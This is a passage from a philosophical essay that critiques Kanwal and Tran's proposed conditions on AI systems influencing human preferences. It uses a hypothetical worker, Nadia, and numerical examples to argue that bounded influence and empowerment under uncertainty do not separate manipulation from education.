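*Bounded influence* is a better obstacle. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person can be expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline. The condition limits both each distance and their sum. Option B changes Nadia's preferences so much that any reasonable limits would rule it out.

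Milder manipulation could still get through. Suppose a weaker treatment moves her a distance of 0.5 in the first year and she stays there through the tenth, for a sum of 5. Lessons that move her 0.1 further each year reach 1 by the tenth year, for a sum of 5.5. A budget of 5.2 would then allow the treatment and forbid the lessons. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each Δ(*t*) to control the speed of change, but as defined, it caps how far she may have moved by any given time. A cap of 0.6 would allow the treatment and stop the lessons after six years.

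Kanwal and Tran can avoid this by changing the baseline. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, and Nadia's lessons may count as no influence at all when compared with an ordinary music teacher's. But anyone who chooses that baseline for C and inaction for B must already have decided which of them is education. They also concede that inaction is the wrong baseline where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The village women's contentment is a similar case, since a strict limit on influence might have blocked the programme that ended it.

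The fifth condition, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or when her preferences are unstable. This could delay the firm at the start. Once the treatment has worked, Nadia's preferences are simple and steady, so the condition protects her much less just when she has most to lose. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it, and they present all five conditions as one possible set with many details unresolved.

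The goal offers some protection, because they define true well-being to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. If friendship is part of flourishing, a life of contented sorting has low well-being whatever the sorter says. This is close to Nussbaum's solution, but an idealising subjectivist can't adopt it unchanged. They would have to show that friendship matters because Nadia's own values, idealised before the treatment began, favour it.
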